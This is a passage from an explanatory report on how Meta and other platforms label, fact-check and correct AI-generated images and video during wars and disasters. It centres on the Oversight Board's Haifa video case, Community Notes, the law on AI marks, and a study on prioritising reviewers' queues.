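Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board selected the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The Board agreed that the video didn't meet that standard, but found that Meta should have given it the strongest AI label. Meta told the Board that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant, but by that reasoning any platform could avoid labeling a video by waiting long enough.

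The Board also asked who was behind the page. Meta then investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for inflating engagement and one for its link to an account already disabled. This deleted the page and the video before the Board ruled in March, nearly nine months after the post appeared, that the post should have had a label.

The page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's scheme for paying creators. The Board thought that enforcing the rules on fake accounts earlier could have prevented the harm. This approach avoids having to decide whether a particular picture is real. But deleting a page also deletes any genuine pictures on it, so a mistake about an account can do more damage than a mistake about one post.

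### Meta's three labels

| Label | What it is for | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Content that AI made or altered | Software, if a still image has recognised metadata or the poster discloses the use of AI |
| High Risk | Digitally made or altered content that is very likely to deceive the public about something important | Meta's policy staff, after someone escalates the post |
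| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | Meta's policy staff, after someone escalates the post |

The Haifa post couldn't get an automatic label because it was a video and the poster hadn't disclosed the use of AI. Staff could have labeled it, but only if somebody had passed it to them.

Meta's disclosure rule covers realistic video and audio but not still images, and a screenshot usually loses the metadata that Meta's software reads. An AI image without metadata therefore gets no label unless the person posting it chooses to disclose that it is AI-made or staff intervene. Weeks after the Haifa video appeared, the Board found other versions and screenshots of it on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

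None of these labels reduces a post's reach. Users who try to share a post with a high-risk label may see a pop-up, which might discourage some of them from sharing it. Some Board members thought this was too weak for a war and wanted Meta to show such posts to fewer people or stop recommending them. A "false" rating from a fact-checker would have reduced the video's reach.

### Why the crisis protocol made little difference

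Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol gives staff extra measures to use during wars and disasters. The protocol had covered Israel since the attacks of October 2023, and Meta extended it to Iran at the start of the June 2025 war. Meta also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral claims.

Activating the protocol doesn't automatically change how the moderation software works. Meta lowered its thresholds for graphic content in October 2023, but it didn't change its automated moderation in June 2025, so the software assessed the Haifa video with its usual models and thresholds.

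A lower threshold wouldn't have helped this time, because the software had already flagged the video. There were too few people to review flagged posts. If fact-checkers can review 50 posts a day and the software sends them 500, a post chosen at random has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If a lower threshold doubles the queue to 1,000, the chance falls to 5%.

Meta also relied on outside organisations, called Trusted Partners, to warn it about dangerous false claims. Because none had mentioned the video, Meta concluded that it posed no imminent danger. The Board objected that Meta should be able to assess the danger itself, especially since many partners said the company had become less responsive to them.

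### What the Board asked for

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Board co-chair Khaled Mansour summarises the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Find dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already part of its work |
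| Show Content Credentials clearly wherever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI-generated content | Partly implemented |
| Attach credentials and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Apply high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

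Of the recommendations, applying high-risk labels more often would have made the most difference to the Haifa video, but Meta hasn't committed to it. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

To show that it doesn't depend on partners, Meta pointed to the lists, prepared with experts before critical events, that it keeps of harmful claims. Mansour objects that this works only for crises Meta can predict. A list might include false reports that a city has been destroyed, but it can't include a specific false evacuation order that someone invents next week.

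The Board plans to judge progress on high-risk labels by how many Meta applies each quarter. That count would show whether Meta is using the labels, but a company could raise it by labelling genuine photographs. The Board's test for detection tools is better because the Board asks for performance data by language and country, and for periods when the crisis protocol was active.

In September 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* described a similar failure outside a war. A Scottish councillor and another person reported a fake video of her and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed the post at either stage. According to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, the Board asked Meta to prioritize AI content that people report.

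### Would more labels and fewer removals help?

In both the 2025 case and the Al-Shifa case of 2023, the problem was that nobody looked at the post. In the Al-Shifa case, software wrongly removed evidence of a war and rejected the appeal, and the Board criticised Meta for allowing this. In 2025, software correctly flagged a post, but nothing was done about it. The Board's current call for software to help Meta label far more posts therefore conflicts less with its 2023 criticism than it seems to.

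Labelling is also easier to undo than removal, and it keeps evidence visible. This resolves part of the conflict, but experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that a wrong AI label can still make people doubt a true story.

Automatic labels would also often be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 crisis images, 154 of Gemini's 274 flags were on real photographs. Having people check all 274 before the platform labelled any could remove most of those mistakes, and would take about 46 hours at ten minutes per image. It would still miss the 80 fakes that Gemini hadn't flagged.

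Meta exempts some AI content from fact-checking of its authenticity if it already has a transparency label and the poster has disclosed what is misleading about it. This makes sense for an openly artificial picture, but it means that a label with no effect on a post's reach can replace a fact-check rating that would have reduced it.

The Board was divided over the councillor's video. Most members thought a High Risk AI label would have been right if the video hadn't broken the rules on hate speech. Some found that label too restrictive and preferred AI Info. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels.

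### Fact-checkers outside the United States

Outside the United States, Meta still relies on the fact-checkers it pays. When they rate a post false or altered, Meta notifies the person who posted it, and there is a way to appeal.

Meta's fact-checking system is short of capacity. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the Serbian protest video relabelled as a pro-Duterte rally reached the fact-checkers' queue, but nobody reviewed it because of the "high volume of posts". During the June 2025 war, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites media reports that Meta has renewed its fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less funding.

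Lowering a post's visibility while it waits for review, as Meta did with that video, can slow the spread of a fake. But when the post is a genuine photograph, software alone determines how many people see it, and nobody discovers the mistake if no reviewer reaches the post.

### Community Notes

In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's notes. A note must link to a source. Meta publishes it only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach or count against the person who shared the post.

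Meta adapted its system from X's open-source algorithm. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts how contributor u will rate note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generously the contributor rates notes, and f_u and f_n place the contributor and the note on a scale of viewpoints. i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint, and the system publishes the note if i_n is high enough. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, f_u × f_n accounts for the difference and i_n stays low.

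This makes it harder for one group to impose a note, but in a war it can also block a true one. A note confirming that a photograph of a bombed school is genuine may never appear if supporters of the attacking side reject it. An internet shutdown makes this problem worse by excluding the people who know the place.

The figures on speed and coverage come mostly from X and cover every kind of post, not only crisis images. One study cited by the Board found that notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post. Another put the average delay at 26 hours and found that 8.3% of proposed notes were published. Meta reported in September 2025 that its own system had published about 6% of proposed notes.

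The effect of these delays depends on how quickly people lose interest in a post. If a post's views halve every day, about 47% of its views are still to come after 26 hours, but only 15% after 65.7 hours. If they halve every 12 hours, the shares are 22% and 2%.

Notes covered very few posts during the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in Britain. Five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note. Some of the posts may not have needed one, so this doesn't measure recall. But VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos found notes were largely invisible to users during the riots.

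Coverage is low partly because the standards for publishing notes are strict. Those standards also keep out bad notes, but not all of them. In October 2023, some notes on X supported the false claim that AI had made the photograph of a burnt body. Manipulation is another risk. In research on X, 5–20% of raters could suppress a helpful note by acting together, and a note on Meta's platforms remains open to new ratings for two weeks after it appears.

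The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in crisis or long conflicts. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it would consider the Board's criteria when planning any expansion abroad. It didn't rule out any particular country.

### What the law adds

The EU AI Act's rule on machine-readable marks has applied to new AI tools since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, when their grace period ended. In June, the Commission also published a code of practice on how to mark and label AI content. Wu and colleagues point out that the code is voluntary, unlike the duties in the Act.

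These marks could help platforms label more still images automatically, but not those made on a home computer with a model that doesn't add marks.

China places labelling duties on services that generate or distribute AI content, but a label doesn't protect someone there from being detained for spreading a false report of an emergency. Wu and colleagues cite state media reports that the authorities detained the publisher of a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post had an AI label. Police also detained a 49-year-old woman over an AI-generated video of a road collapse in Shanghai and said she had wanted to attract followers, according to TRT World's *Chinese police detain woman over fake AI-generated video of Shanghai road collapse*.

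It is reasonable to treat a labelled picture as false if its caption claims that a real bridge has fallen. But detention is far more serious than a label or removal, and it lets the state decide which emergencies are real. Governments elsewhere have used laws against "fake news" to censor journalists and dissidents. Fear of detention could stop a witness from posting a genuine photograph of a collapse that officials have not yet confirmed.

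### How to correct a wrong flag

Suppose a photographer posts a genuine picture of a damaged hospital and a platform labels it AI-generated. Correcting the mistake takes four steps.

1. **Tell the photographer.** The notice should explain what the platform did and why. If the platform has secretly reduced the picture's reach, the photographer can't contest a decision they don't know about. The notice should also say whether the problem is the picture or the caption, because they call for different evidence.
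2. **Have a person read the appeal.** The reviewer should be able to examine the original file and other photographs from the scene. A second classifier score isn't enough, as in the Al-Shifa appeal. Fact-check ratings can be appealed, but Community Notes can't. Meta is considering letting users request more ratings of a note, which would return the question to volunteers instead of giving it to someone responsible for an answer.
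3. **Correct the source of the flag and every copy.** If the label came from an entry in an image bank, restoring one post isn't enough. The Colombian police cartoon stayed in Meta's bank after 210 successful appeals. The platform should suspend the entry first, so that it stops producing new flags, then restore the existing copies. If it shared the entry with other companies, it should tell them too.
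4. **Tell the people who saw the flag.** Removing a label silently leaves them with the false belief that the picture was fake.

When Meta publishes a Community Note, it notifies people who had shared or commented on the post. It could send them a similar notice when it withdraws a flag. The notice wouldn't reach people who saw the flag but didn't share or comment on the post, and platforms can't remove the flag from screenshots. AI or Not changed its verdict on the image of the burnt body, but millions of people had already seen the original result.

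Correcting a wrong label quickly matters as much as catching a fake quickly. If a photograph's views halve every day, a wrong label that stays on for the first three days covers about 88% of the views the photograph will ever get. A platform could suspend a disputed label when a photographer supplies an original file, but people spreading fakes would abuse this unless someone checked the file quickly. The Oversight Board is too slow to help during a crisis. In the Haifa case, it only selected the case more than five months after the post.

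### Which posts should people review first?

Reviewers can't read everything, so the order of the queue matters. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking false claims by severity, which it divides into how believable a claim is and how much harm it would do if people believed it.

Two of their examples show why both believability and potential harm matter. A false picture of a flooded Disney World after Hurricane Milton is believable but unlikely to put anyone in danger. A claim that the flood had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park could do more harm, but few people would believe it. By contrast, survivors could believe a false report that federal disaster aid was a loan, and so not apply for it.

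The researchers used GPT-5.1 to extract false claims from 911 Reddit posts about two 2024 hurricanes and the 2025 California wildfires. The model examined each post's text, pictures, video and links, then searched the web for evidence. Three people checked 600 of these claims and confirmed that 98–99% were false. This check doesn't show how often the system would call a true post false, because other researchers had already labelled every post as false information. The researchers also didn't measure how many false claims the system missed.

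The same three people rated each claim as high or low on both parts of severity. The table shows how often models agreed with the majority rating across both disasters.

| Model | Believability | Harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, given examples rated by people | 91% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1, given only the instructions | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B, given examples rated by people | 72% | 76% | 54% |

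GPT-5.1 was good at judging what people would believe but much weaker at judging harm. The annotators found harm difficult too, and all three agreed on 82% of the hurricane claims and 76% of the wildfire claims. Many people could have believed the Haifa video, but its harm was also difficult to judge, and Board members disagreed about how to count harm short of imminent violence.

A platform should also consider how many people have yet to see a post. A simple score for each minute of a reviewer's time is

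q × V × b × h / t,

where q is the probability that the claim is false, V is the number of expected future views, b is the share of viewers likely to believe it, h is the harm to each believer and t is the review time in minutes. Suppose two posts are equally likely to be false and take equally long to check. A fake picture of a burning landmark has 100,000 views to come, 30% of viewers will believe it, and h is 1. A false evacuation map has only 5,000 views to come, but 60% will believe it and h is 50. The map scores five times as high, so reviewers should check it first.

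Platforms should put appeals against wrong flags in the same queue as suspected fakes. If software has labelled a genuine evacuation map as fake, people may stay in danger, so reviewers should handle an appeal against that label before most suspected fakes. Yao and colleagues' framework ranks only claims already judged false, so a platform using it would need to add the harm of rejecting true ones.

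Harm ratings are wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a platform should use them to order its review queue but not to discard posts. It could also reserve a tenth of its reviewers' time for posts chosen at random. That would catch some dangerous posts that the software had ranked too low, and show how often the ranking was wrong.
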